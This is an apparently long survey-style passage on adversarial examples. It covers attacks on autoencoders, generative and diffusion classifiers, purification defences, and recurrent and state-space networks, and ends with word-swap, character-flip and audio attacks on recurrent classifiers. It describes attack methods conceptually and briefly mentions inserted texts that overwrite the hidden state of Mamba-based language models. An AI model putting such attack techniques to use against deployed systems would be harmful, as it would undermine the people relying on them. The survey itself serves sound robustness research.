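An autoencoder's encoder is an ordinary network that an attacker can target directly. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, altered images so that the encoder gave them nearly the same code as a chosen target. The decoder then rebuilt the target instead of the original. When they aimed for a typical 0 on MNIST, almost every attacked digit was rebuilt as a 0, while random noise of the same size had no significant effect.

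The changes were fairly large, averaging 2.96 in length, or about 0.1 per pixel. In a test on photographs of house numbers, 11 of 12 altered pictures came out of the autoencoder as a 0, but two of the 12 already looked like a 0 before they went in. Kos and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the codes, and attacks reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the digits that fooled this classifier still did not come out of the autoencoder as the target digit, so the classifier was easier to fool than the autoencoder.

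Schott and colleagues avoided this weakness by using the encoder only in training. Their method, analysis by synthesis, has one autoencoder per digit. To classify an image, it tries 10,000 random codes for each digit, takes the one that best explains the image, and improves it with 20 gradient steps. Each code has only eight numbers, so each digit's generator can produce little besides versions of that digit. The classifier was 99.0% accurate on clean images.

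They attacked it and several other models in many ways and counted an image as correctly classified only if every attack failed:

| Model | Total length up to 1.5 | Every pixel by up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels by any amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, pixels rounded | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Nearest training digit | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Adversarially trained network | 35% | 88% | 0% |
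| Analysis by synthesis | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, pixels rounded | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The adversarially trained network did well only against the changes it had trained on, which were up to 0.3 per pixel. Analysis by synthesis did not train on any adversarial examples. Its 80% in the first column fits the guarantee for classifiers that compare distances. Its 8% in the second column does not contradict that guarantee, because changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces a change of length 8.4, more than five times the limit in the first column.

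Simpler methods account for some of the robustness. Rounding each pixel to black or white raised an ordinary network from 0% to 64% in the second column, so the generative model accounts for only a small part of the 77% below it. In the first column, comparing an image with stored training digits reached 53%. The generators added 27 points and raised clean accuracy from 96.9% to 99.0%.

As the discriminative view predicts, the attacks on analysis by synthesis often produced images that a person could read as either digit. Krotov and Hopfield obtained similar images from prototypes.

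It is less certain that the 80% would hold up under a better attack. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that their model might have an unfair advantage because the search for a code has no usable derivative. To compensate, they estimated gradients numerically, ran attacks that use only the final label, and designed an attack for their model that moves the image in small steps towards the best match a wrong digit's generator can find. The team that defeated deep Bayes left open whether its attacks would also work on this model. Schott and colleagues said that their design, which uses a separate autoencoder for each class, would not scale efficiently to more classes or more complex images.

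### What goes wrong with photographs

Fetaya and colleagues tested a version of Glow, a reversible network that computes an image's exact likelihood, on digits and photographs. When trained only to maximise likelihood, it classified 96.9% of MNIST digits correctly but only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding a classification loss raised the CIFAR-10 figure to about 84% and made the likelihoods slightly worse. The classifiers they attacked were trained with this added loss, so they were partly discriminative.

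Each classifier rejected images of low likelihood, so an attack also had to avoid detection. Fetaya and colleagues used two attacks. The first was their gradient attack with a penalty for being detected. The second, the boundary attack, uses only the classifier's predicted labels. It starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the image under attack, without letting the classifier assign the correct label. Fetaya and colleagues treated rejection as an extra class, which the boundary attack also had to avoid.

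| Attack on classifier and detector together | MNIST, length up to 1.5 | CIFAR-10, length up to 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 14–17% succeeded | 3–6% succeeded |
| Boundary attack | 0% succeeded | 100% succeeded |

A perturbation of length 0.13, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by less than one of its 256 levels. If Fetaya and colleagues had used only the gradient attack, they would have concluded that the photograph model was more robust than the digit model. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma had run the same type of gradient attack on their airplane and frog images, with similarly favourable results, but they had not run the boundary attack.

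Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of real images from different classes in varying proportions to find out why the boundary attack worked so well on photographs. On MNIST, the likelihood fell as the blend moved away from either digit, and every blend passed the detector for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend of all 1,179 pairs passed, although the detector rejected about a fifth of the real test images. The model also assigned the blends a slightly higher likelihood on average than real photographs. An attacker could therefore move from one class to another without passing through a region of low likelihood.

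Fetaya and colleagues attributed the difference to how much of an image its class determines. Most of a digit's pixels are easy to predict if you know it is a 7, but you can't predict much about a cat's pose or background just from knowing that a photograph shows a cat. To test this, they put MNIST digits on backgrounds from CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but blends of these images had high likelihoods, as blends of CIFAR-10 images did. This is good evidence that varied backgrounds made the detector fail, because the digits had not changed. However, they reported results on these images only for blends, not for attacks.

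The likelihood can also be misleading for pictures unrelated to the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and then gave it photographs of house numbers. Glow assigned these a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 images. The house numbers needed an average of 2.389 bits per colour value, compared with 3.464 for the CIFAR-10 images, a difference of about 3,300 bits over a whole image.

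Two other types of generative model, an autoencoder and a model that predicts pixels one at a time, also gave the house numbers higher likelihoods. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers instead, it did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods. In a simplified version of Glow, the smaller variance of the house-number images partly explained their higher likelihoods. The same explanation may apply to Fetaya and colleagues' blends, since averaging two unrelated photographs in equal parts roughly halves the variance of their pixel values.

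Neither result rules out a robust classifier based on $p(x|y)$, because a model can rank the labels correctly for an image whose overall likelihood is meaningless. But both are strong evidence against using a low $p(x)$ to detect attacks on photographs, at least with the generative models available in 2018 and 2019.

### Classifying by removing noise

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, provide a different estimate of $p(x|y)$. During training, a programmer adds random noise to a photograph and gives the network the noisy copy, the noise level and the label. The network learns to recover the original. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) describes how to use such a network as a classifier:

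1. Choose a candidate label, such as "cat".
2. Add noise to the image and have the network remove it, on the assumption that the image shows a cat.
3. Measure the squared distance between the result and the original image.
4. Repeat this at many noise levels, with different random noise, and average the errors.
5. Do the same for every other label, and choose the label with the smallest average error.

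In symbols, the error for label $y$ and the resulting probability are

$$e_y=\frac{1}{DT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[w_t\,\|h_\theta(x_t,\sigma_t,y)-x_0\|_2^2\big],\qquad p(y|x_0)\approx\frac{e^{-e_y}}{\sum_{\hat y}e^{-e_{\hat y}}}$$

Here $x_0$ is the image, $x_t$ is a copy with random noise $\epsilon$ added at level $\sigma_t$, and $h_\theta$ is the network. $D$ is the number of colour values, $T$ is the number of noise levels, and $w_t$ is the weight of level $t$. The method works because a suitably weighted denoising error gives a lower bound on $\log p(x_0|y)$, which the classifier uses in place of the likelihood.

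Suppose heavy noise leaves only the rough outline of a cat. A network given the label "cat" may restore pointed ears and whiskers, while one given the label "dog" may restore a muzzle, which is farther from the original. With very little noise, nearly everything is still visible and the label hardly affects the result. The classes are therefore probably easiest to tell apart at high noise levels, where the noise is much larger than a perturbation of 8/255.

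According to *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier*, diffusion classifiers had state-of-the-art robustness in tests against several kinds of attack, even though their training used no adversarial examples of any kind. This is the most favourable result so far for a generative classifier on photographs. Deep Bayes, by contrast, needed the features of an ordinary classifier to label photographs accurately.

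The exact level of robustness is uncertain because the test sample was small. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) used 512 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, because running AutoAttack on the full test set would have taken too much computation. On a sample that size, a classifier with a true robust accuracy of 70% could score four points higher or lower by chance.

They also added a step before classification that adjusts the image five times to make it more likely under the diffusion model, changing each colour value by up to 8/255. Computing exact gradients for an attack on the whole system would mean differentiating through these adjustments, which requires second derivatives. The default adaptive attack avoided this by computing the gradient as if the adjustments left the image unchanged. That is a reasonable approximation, but an attacker with exact gradients might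 find errors that this attack misses. RobustBench's rules exclude this defence for both its randomness and its optimisation loop, so its score is hard to compare with those in the ranking.

A certified result avoids the problem of weak attacks, because it is a proof that no perturbation below a stated length can change the answer. Averaging a classifier's output over noisy copies of the image makes such proofs possible. If two images are close together, their noisy copies are hard to tell apart, so the average must be similar for both. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 per colour value and an attacker makes a change of length 0.25, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can shift by at most 0.20, however erratic the network is. The answer can't change if the top label leads every other label by more than the attacker can remove.

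This reasoning applies to any classifier that averages its output over noise, including a discriminative one. A certificate for a diffusion classifier therefore doesn't show that modelling $p(x|y)$ made it robust. The diffusion model may still be essential for accuracy, because the classifier has to work on very noisy images and the model was trained to remove noise. To separate the effect of modelling $p(x|y)$ from that of averaging, one would have to compare the diffusion classifier with a discriminative network trained on equally noisy images and averaged in the same way.

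### Cleaning the input first

In purification, a generative model only cleans the input, and an ordinary classifier then chooses the label. A successful purifier would therefore show that perturbations can be removed, but not that generative classifiers are robust.

Several groups proposed purifiers, including Defense-GAN, PixelDefend and MagNet, built on different generative models. Schott and colleagues reported that by 2018 none had proved effective under stronger evaluations.

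ME-Net, a related defence among the thirteen in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, shows how such claims can fail even after careful testing. It deletes a random selection of pixels and rebuilds the image using a mathematical method for filling gaps in a table of numbers, not a trained generative model. Its developers had attacked it with gradients computed as if this cleaning step left the image unchanged, and had tried many random starting points. *On Adaptive Attacks* repeated this attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and measured 35% robust accuracy for an ordinarily trained version and 50% for an adversarially trained one.

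When the team then averaged each gradient over 40 random selections of pixels, the two figures fell to 15% and 32%. Adversarial training without the cleaning step gave more than 40%, so adding ME-Net had made the network less robust. Much of its apparent robustness had come from randomness that the first attack did not average out.

Some of the gain was probably real. When the team removed the cleaning step and attacked the ordinarily trained network behind it, they could not push its accuracy below 10%, whereas ordinary CIFAR-10 networks fall to zero. Training on damaged and rebuilt images seems to have made the network's features slightly more robust.

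ME-Net is a reason for caution about the 2023 diffusion classifier. That system also adjusts the image before classifying it, and its default adaptive attack used the same gradient approximation. The system's robust accuracy might also fall under a stronger attack, but not necessarily as far, because a diffusion classifier rather than an ordinary one makes the final decision.

### Generative classifiers trained on attacks

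Adversarial training can also produce a generative classifier. In a 2020 design by Yin and colleagues, each class has its own detector, a network trained to give high scores to clean images of that class and low scores to attacked images of all other classes. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, or rejects the image if that score is too low.

The original attack on this classifier left it with 55% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a threshold that rejected 5% of ordinary images. That attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but a perturbation can fail by raising the true class's score just as much. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* targeted each wrong class in turn and raised its score relative to the highest of the others. Robust accuracy fell to 37%, below that of standard adversarial training. More steps and restarts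 lowered it by only about one more point, so the remaining robustness appears to be real.

Yin presented a smaller and better version in *Generative Robust Classification*. It treats each detector's score as the logarithm of $p(x|y)$ up to a constant, and learns a separate constant for each class. In practice, the constants had almost no effect on accuracy. Yin compared the result with an adversarially trained discriminative network of similar total size, using perturbations of length up to 0.5:

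| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generative | 88.12% | 72.27% |
| Discriminative | 90.83% | 70.17% |

The generative classifier's lead grew with the size of the test perturbations, even though it had trained on smaller ones, of length 0.3 instead of 0.5. When Yin altered random starting images until each classifier was confident of a given class, the generative classifier's images were closer to real photographs by a standard measure of image quality, which also fits the discriminative view.

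However, a lead of 2.1 points is small enough for the choice of attack to matter. Yin adopted the idea of attacking each wrong class in turn, but the published formula only raises that class's score, without trying to lower the true class's score. An attack that used the difference between the two scores might succeed more often. The two classifiers also differ in design, since one uses ten small networks and the other uses a single large one.

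Even if the lead is real, most of the robustness comes from adversarial training, which both classifiers received. Also, although the detectors are called generative, each learns to tell its own class from the other nine, which is closer to discriminative training than to learning how likely an image is.

Li, Kumar and Pathak found that generative classifiers avoid some shortcuts, which also suggests that these classifiers learn more of the object. But a classifier can ignore a misleading background and still be vulnerable to attack. Fetaya and colleagues' model classified digits on random photographic backgrounds with 98% accuracy, but it also gave high likelihoods to blends of two different digits. The same failure had let the boundary attack succeed on every CIFAR-10 image.

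## Arguments for and against carrying the explanation over to recurrent networks

The explanations so far come mostly from networks that process a whole image at once. A recurrent network reads its input step by step and carries a state forward, so it might not share the weakness, or might share it for a different reason. The argument that it does share the weakness starts from the fact that any recurrent network can be rewritten as an ordinary layered one.

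### Unfolding a recurrent network

A gradient attack needs to know how the output responds to each part of the input. In a layered network, the chain rule gives the answer by multiplying the effects of successive layers. A recurrent network contains a loop, because the state feeds back into itself, and the chain rule does not apply directly to a loop. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed the loop by unfolding the network. They replaced the state at each step with the formula that produces it, and repeated this back to the start. For a sequence of three steps, the result is

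$$h_3=\tanh\big(W\tanh(W\tanh(Wh_0+Ux_1+b)+Ux_2+b)+Ux_3+b\big)$$

This is a three-layer network that uses the same weights in every layer and receives a new piece of the input at each. The chain rule now gives its Jacobian, the table of derivatives that shows how each output depends on each input. For the effect of step $t$ on the final state $h_T$,

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_t}=D_TW\,D_{T-1}W\cdots D_{t+1}W\,D_tU$$

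where the diagonal matrix $D_k$ contains the slopes of the tanh function at step $k$, all between 0 and 1. An attacker can use these derivatives just as they would for an image. Papernot and colleagues point out that the fast gradient sign method works on any recurrent network with a differentiable loss and continuous inputs.

Unfolding shows that an attacker can compute a gradient, but not that a small change is enough to cause an error. The argument relies on two further similarities to establish the second point.

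One argument for carrying the explanation over is that a recurrent classifier usually learns $p(y|x)$ from labels, as an image classifier does, and nothing in Nguyen and colleagues' argument depends on images. Once a classifier of film reviews has learned that "excellent" separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, learning how a favourable review usually develops would improve its score little. This argument depends on the training objective and not on recurrence, so it would not apply to a generative classifier, which a programmer could build by training one recurrent network per class to predict each word from the words before it.

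The other similarity is linearity. The LSTM's memory cell shows why Goodfellow and colleagues thought LSTMs too linear to resist attack:

$$c_t=f_t\circ c_{t-1}+i_t\circ z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the new content, $f_t$ and $i_t$ are gates with values between 0 and 1, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. When both gates are close to 1, the cell keeps a running total of the new content. But the gates depend on the input, so an LSTM is close to linear only while an attack leaves them nearly unchanged.

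A recurrent network with no nonlinear functions at all is exactly a weighted sum of its past inputs. In the notation of Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs*, and leaving out a scaling factor, its output is

$$y_t=\sum_{j=0}^{t}L_j\,x_{t-j},\qquad L_j=CW^jF$$

where $F$ feeds the input into the state and $C$ reads the output from it. The linear argument about images then applies with time steps in place of pixels.

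### Memory lets small changes add up

Suppose a network reads 100 of the weak features from Tsipras and colleagues, one per step. Each feature is 0.3 times the label, which is $+1$ or $-1$, plus zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single feature has the same sign as the label only 62% of the time.

If the state is the sum of all 100 numbers, its mean is 30 times the label and its standard deviation is 10. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the state matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.6 against the label changes the mean to −30 times the label, and accuracy falls to 0.1%.

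Now suppose the state halves at each step before the new number is added, so only the last few numbers matter. The state's mean is 0.6 times the label and its standard deviation is about 1.15, so the network is right only about 70% of the time. The same attack reduces its accuracy to 30%.

| State update | No attack | Every step shifted by 0.6 | Last step alone shifted by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_t=h_{t-1}+x_t$ | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
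| $h_t=0.99\,h_{t-1}+x_t$ | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| $h_t=0.5\,h_{t-1}+x_t$ | 69.8% | 30.2% | 30.2% |

The same memory that makes weak cues useful also lets small changes add up. The halving network loses less under the full attack only because it used so little of the evidence, and altering one step harms it as much as altering a hundred. A shift of 0.6 is not tiny next to noise of size 1, but longer sequences need smaller shifts. With 10,000 steps, which is less than a second of sound at common sampling rates, the cues can be as weak as in Tsipras and colleagues' task, where a shift of 0.06 was enough.

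The example combines two of the explanations, because each number is a non-robust feature and the linear state adds up the shifts. As in the original task, learning more about each class would not help.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a state-space model that predicts future values instead of labels. In a simplified linear version, a single matrix turns past values into forecasts, and the most damaging perturbation lies along the direction this matrix stretches most. If the state tends to grow from step to step, their bound on the damage increases exponentially with the length of the input. They also argue that these models are accurate because they respond almost linearly, and that this same property lets an attacker design effective perturbations without access to the model.

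### Discrete words and unreachable steps

Text is the clearest obstacle to this argument. An attacker can change a pixel by one level out of 256, but cannot move a word part of the way from "good" to "fine". Papernot and colleagues ran into this problem because their network converted each word into a list of 128 numbers, and only about 10,000 such lists corresponded to words. The gradient may point to a list that matches no word, so they picked the dictionary word closest to the direction of the gradient. Such a swap can also change the meaning of the text so that a person would label it differently, in which case the result is not an adversarial example.

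The objection is strong for text but does not apply to speech or sensor readings, which are continuous. Even text allows many small changes. If every word in a 71-word review had just one acceptable synonym, the review would have more than $10^{21}$ versions. If each synonym shifts the evidence slightly, an attacker can combine many of them, as in the example. But the gradient is then only a rough guide to which combination works, and a harmful combination may not exist.

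An attacker may also be able to change only a small part of the sequence, such as one sentence of a long document. The table shows that altering a single step barely affects a state that sums a hundred steps.

Gates weaken this objection. A single input that pushes an LSTM's forget gate $f_t$ to zero erases everything the cell has accumulated. If that happened to the summing network with ten steps left, its accuracy would fall from 99.9% to about 83%, and if it happened on the last step, only that step would count. Mamba has a similar mechanism, since it multiplies its old state by a factor that depends on the current input and can be close to zero. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) describes short inserted texts that overwrite the state of such models, which then lose information from earlier in the document. A reader would notice the inserted text,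 so these are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, but they show that an attacker does not need to reach every step.

Input-dependent updates may be a more general weakness. According to *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (2024), a stable state-space model with fixed parameters has a fixed upper limit on its output error under attack, whereas the limit for Mamba, whose parameters depend on the input, could be almost infinite. Attacks may not produce errors close to that limit, however.

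### Forgetting

The halving state is an example of a contracting state, in which differences shrink at every step. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, define this for any update rule $\phi$. If the network is in state $h$ or $h'$ and receives the same input $x$, then

$$\|\phi(h,x)-\phi(h',x)\|\le\lambda\,\|h-h'\|\quad\text{for some }\lambda<1$$

In the tanh network, a disturbance to the hidden state fades if $W$ shrinks every vector to at most a fraction $\lambda<1$ of its length. With $\lambda=0.5$, the disturbance falls to at most about a millionth of its original size in 20 steps.

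This is a real form of protection. If a change of size $\epsilon$ in one input moves the next state by at most $L\epsilon$, then changing every input by that amount moves the final state by at most

$$L\epsilon\,(1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\cdots)=\frac{L\epsilon}{1-\lambda}$$

however long the sequence is. *Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input* (2022) follows a perturbation from step to step in this way to limit the error in a classifier's output. Networks that amplify differences have no such guarantee. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) notes that no single limit then holds for every sequence length. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) gives a condition under which some perturbation always drives the state steadily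 away from its normal path.

But the limit can be too high to protect the network. With $\lambda=0.5$ it is $2L\epsilon$, and with $\lambda=0.99$ it is $100L\epsilon$. The middle row of the table is a contracting network with $\lambda=0.99$, and the attack still reduces its accuracy from 99.8% to 0.2%. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) therefore treats low sensitivity to the input as a property that a designer has to ensure in addition to contraction.

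Miller and Hardt also proved that a contracting network makes almost the same predictions as one that receives only the last $k$ inputs, where $k$ grows as $\lambda$ approaches 1. If $L$ and the largest input are both 1, and the states may differ by 0.001, then 11 steps are enough for $\lambda=0.5$ and about 1,150 for $\lambda=0.99$. Under further conditions, gradient descent also finds nearly the same solution for both networks. The shortened network is an ordinary layered one, so the recurrent networks that forget quickly are the ones most like the networks already known to be vulnerable. Forgetting gives no reason to expect them to resist changes to the inputs they still use.

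Forgetting also makes a network more vulnerable to changes near the end of the sequence. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved that in many state-space models, including Mamba, an input's influence on later outputs falls exponentially with distance. They gave CIFAR-10 images to a Mamba classifier as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Random noise on the first 32 pixels reduced its accuracy from 67.4% to 65.8%, while noise on the last 32 reduced it to 12.6%. The accuracy of a transformer, which does not have this built-in decay, fell from 58.0% to 44.7% with noise on the first 32 pixels and to 53.5% with noise on the last 32. An optimised attack on the last few pixels could presumably do at least as much damage as random noise with smaller changes.

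Some classifiers base their answer on more than the final state. Papernot and colleagues used an LSTM whose outputs were averaged over all the steps. In such a network, a change to the first word affects the answer through the first output, no matter how quickly its effect on later states fades.

Contraction can also reduce accuracy. When Miller and Hardt forced their networks to contract, the LSTMs modelled music as well as before but were clearly worse at predicting text. Simple recurrent networks lost little or no accuracy. If a task requires long memory, a designer can't rely on rapid forgetting to protect the network.

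### Stable memories and hidden weaknesses

Some networks preserve information by correcting disturbances. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) describes this in terms of attractors, each of which is a state that the network, if left alone, moves towards from a certain set of starting states. This correction might pull an altered input back towards a familiar pattern.

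For example, a single unit with the update $h_t=\tanh(2h_{t-1}+x_t)$ settles at either $+0.96$ or $-0.96$ without input, so it can store one yes-or-no answer. Starting at $+0.96$, it recovers from any single disturbance smaller than about 1.9. Even if an attacker shifts every input by $-0.5$, the state stays near $+0.80$. The summing network has no such protection, and the same shift would lower its total by 50 over 100 steps.

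The protection ends abruptly, though. A shift of $-0.6$ makes the state negative after 12 steps, and the state then settles at $-0.96$ even if the attack stops. Pascanu and colleagues point out that inputs need to be able to push a state out of its basin, since otherwise the network could never respond to new information. Robustness depends on how large a push this takes, just as an image classifier's robustness depends on how far an image lies from a class boundary.

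Stable memory also makes that distance harder to measure. Near the attractor, a small change in this unit's state shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. After 60 steps it is more than $10^{46}$ times smaller, and standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds the derivative to zero. An attacker then can't use the gradient to find how to change the early inputs, even though 12 modest shifts would reverse the stored answer.

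Any memory of this kind has the same vanishing gradient. El Hihi and Bengio, in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, summarise a 1994 analysis that found a network can store information reliably only near a stable attractor, where the product of derivatives quickly approaches zero. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019) describes the result as a trade-off between vanishing gradients and memory that withstands noise. A zero gradient may therefore accompany real resistance to small changes, but it doesn't show how large a change the network can withstand.

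Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that gradient masking was common among image defences. Of nine defences accepted at one conference, seven depended on it, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. One cause they identified was repeatedly feeding a network's output back into it, which is equivalent to using a very deep unfolded network. They also listed warning signs, such as an attack that works better without gradients than with them, or one that sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change to the input. Tests of LSTMs are less likely to be misleading for this reason, because LSTMs are designed to preserve gradients over many steps, but an attacker can use those gradients too.

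### Networks that process one input repeatedly

Some recurrent networks process one fixed input, such as a photograph, several times and revise their state on each pass, instead of reading a sequence. The multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked was a network of this type. Two of the objections don't apply to these networks, because altering the image once changes the input to every pass, and forgetting doesn't remove the perturbation.

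Contraction removes the effect of a network's starting state, but not the effect of an input that the network keeps receiving. For example, if the halving state receives the same number $x$ on every pass, it settles at $2x$ wherever it started. If an attacker changes $x$ by $\delta$, the final state changes by $2\delta$, because the altered input enters again each time.

Other designs use the image only to set the starting state and then let the network run, as many associative memories do. Feedback is most likely to remove a perturbation in these designs, because nothing reintroduces it. Such a network can't contract everywhere, or every image would lead to the same final state and get the same label. It needs several basins of attraction, and a small perturbation can still push an image near a boundary into a different basin. Feedback makes the network robust only if training places the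 boundaries far from real images.

### Predictions that could separate the explanations

A successful attack on a recurrent classifier fits every explanation, so it can't show which is right. The explanation based on the bias of training is the hardest to carry over, because the theorems from Vardi, Frei and their colleagues cover only two-layer networks. There are proofs of other training biases in recurrent networks. Emami and colleagues proved that gradient descent biases very wide linear recurrent networks towards short memory. *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation* (2022) proved that, in a simple linear setting, gradient descent finds solutions that still work on longer sequences, although other solutions fit the training data equally well. These results are about memory and sequence length, so any link to adversarial examples is still a guess.

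| Explanation | Prediction for recurrent classifiers | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| They learn only distinguishing details | A few telling words or sounds decide the answer, and meaningless sequences that contain them get high confidence | Classifiers trained only on labels give low confidence to such sequences |
| They use real but fragile patterns | A new network trained on attacked sequences with the attacker's labels can classify ordinary sequences | Attacks succeed and transfer, but the new network learns nothing about the true classes |
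| They respond too linearly | Scores change in nearly straight lines under attack, and small changes do more harm when the state adds up more steps | Scores bend sharply, or memory length makes no difference among equally accurate networks |
| Training favours fragile solutions | A different training method or finer labels give a more robust network from the same sequences | Every method that reaches the same accuracy gives an equally fragile network, although a robust solution exists |

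## Tests on recurrent classifiers of text, speech and time series

Attackers have fooled recurrent classifiers of text, speech, sensor readings and genes. In some tests a person would not notice the change or would still give the original label, but in others the altered input means something different. It is much less clear why the networks fail.

### Changing words and letters

Papernot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced one word after another, guided by the gradient, until the label changed. This worked on all 2,000 reviews they tried. The reviews averaged 71 words, and changing the label took an average of 9.18 replacements.

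The network had trained on these reviews and classified all of them correctly before the attack, compared with only 78.21% of new reviews. It had therefore overfitted and may have been unusually fragile. The attack also did nothing to preserve a review's meaning. In the published example, it replaced the first word of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" with "Excellent". A reader would still recognise a complaint but would notice that something was wrong with the sentence.

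Letters are easier to change without affecting the meaning. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) describes HotFlip, an attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues that uses gradients to choose small edits to characters or words. If the input marks each letter with a 1 in one of many positions, the attacker can estimate how much replacing letter $a$ with letter $b$ would raise the loss $J$:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_b}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_a}$$

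A single gradient calculation therefore ranks every possible swap, and the attacker doesn't have to run the network on each one.

Misspellings can also fool networks that read whole words. *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that misspells important words so that the network treats them all as the same "unknown" word. People still recognize the misspelled words, but the network can no longer tell them apart. This failure has more to do with the network's fixed vocabulary than with the causes proposed for image classifiers.

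Synonym attacks are closer to adversarial images. Alzantot and colleagues published one in 2018 that uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most successful versions of a text. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) describes how the attack picks a word at random, finds words with similar meanings, discards those that don't fit the context, and keeps the one that makes the wrong label most likely. In one example, "terrible" became "horrific", "kids" became "youngsters", and the classifier's label for the review changed from negative, with 78.0% confidence, to positive, with 59.8%.

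*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a more efficient attack. It deletes each word in turn to find which ones affect the classifier's output most, then tries synonyms for those words first. It accepts only synonyms that are the same part of speech and keep the sentence's meaning close to the original, as measured by a separate network. Against an LSTM trained on film reviews, it succeeded 99.7% of the time and changed 5.1% of the words, compared with 97.0% and 14.7% for Alzantot and colleagues' attack.

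Jin and colleagues also asked people to judge 100 short film reviews altered to fool an LSTM. People gave the altered reviews the same labels as the originals 92% of the time, and the average grammar score fell only from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5. Most of the altered reviews were therefore genuine adversarial examples, although a reader who saw both versions would easily spot the difference.

Other attacks have done much worse on this kind of check. In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) fooled an LSTM on 78% of restaurant and business reviews by replacing a single word, chosen to keep the network's representation of the sentence similar. But people labeled only 52.1% of the altered reviews correctly, when guessing would give about 50%. Some of the raters may have been careless, but the attack had clearly changed or obscured the meaning of many of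 the reviews counted in the 78%.

### Signals, genes and computer programs

Speech is a better test of small changes than text because sound is continuous. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a recurrent network that turns recordings into text. With a 100% success rate, they altered recordings so that the network transcribed them as phrases of their choice. Each altered recording was more than 99.9% similar to the original, and the added sound was on average about as quiet relative to the speech as the background noise of a quiet room. The attack required full access to the network, and the altered recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

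DeepSpeech's design makes it hard to tell whether recurrence contributed to the weakness. A recording typically has 16,000 samples per second, which DeepSpeech first condenses into about 50 steps per second. Each step therefore covers around 320 samples, and many small changes can add up within a step before the recurrent part of the network combines the steps.

Attacks can also work on a signal as it arrives. In *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin compute the change to each step from the current input and the network's state, without knowing what comes next. They tested this on GRUs, which are gated recurrent networks similar to LSTMs but simpler. One GRU had to identify a person's activity from nine motion-sensor readings per step, and was 93.41% accurate. With no reading changed by more than 0.15, the attack succeeded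 on this share of the recordings that the network had classified correctly:

| True activity | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Walking | 88.71% |
| Walking upstairs | 84.61% |
| Walking downstairs | 86.11% |
| Sitting | 100% |
| Standing | 100% |
| Lying down | 20.97% |

The network was most easily fooled into confusing standing and sitting, which it sometimes confused even without an attack. Lying down was much harder to disguise, probably because gravity then acts on the sensor from a different direction. Robustness in this test therefore depended heavily on how different the activities already were. It is also unclear what would count as an unnoticeable change here, because people don't normally recognise activities from sensor readings.

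Deka and colleagues also fed MNIST digits to a simple recurrent network one row of pixels at a time. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 61.34% when each pixel could change by 0.05, to 29.76% at 0.1, and to 12.83% at 0.2. People can still read digits altered by 0.2, so processing an image as a sequence gave little protection.

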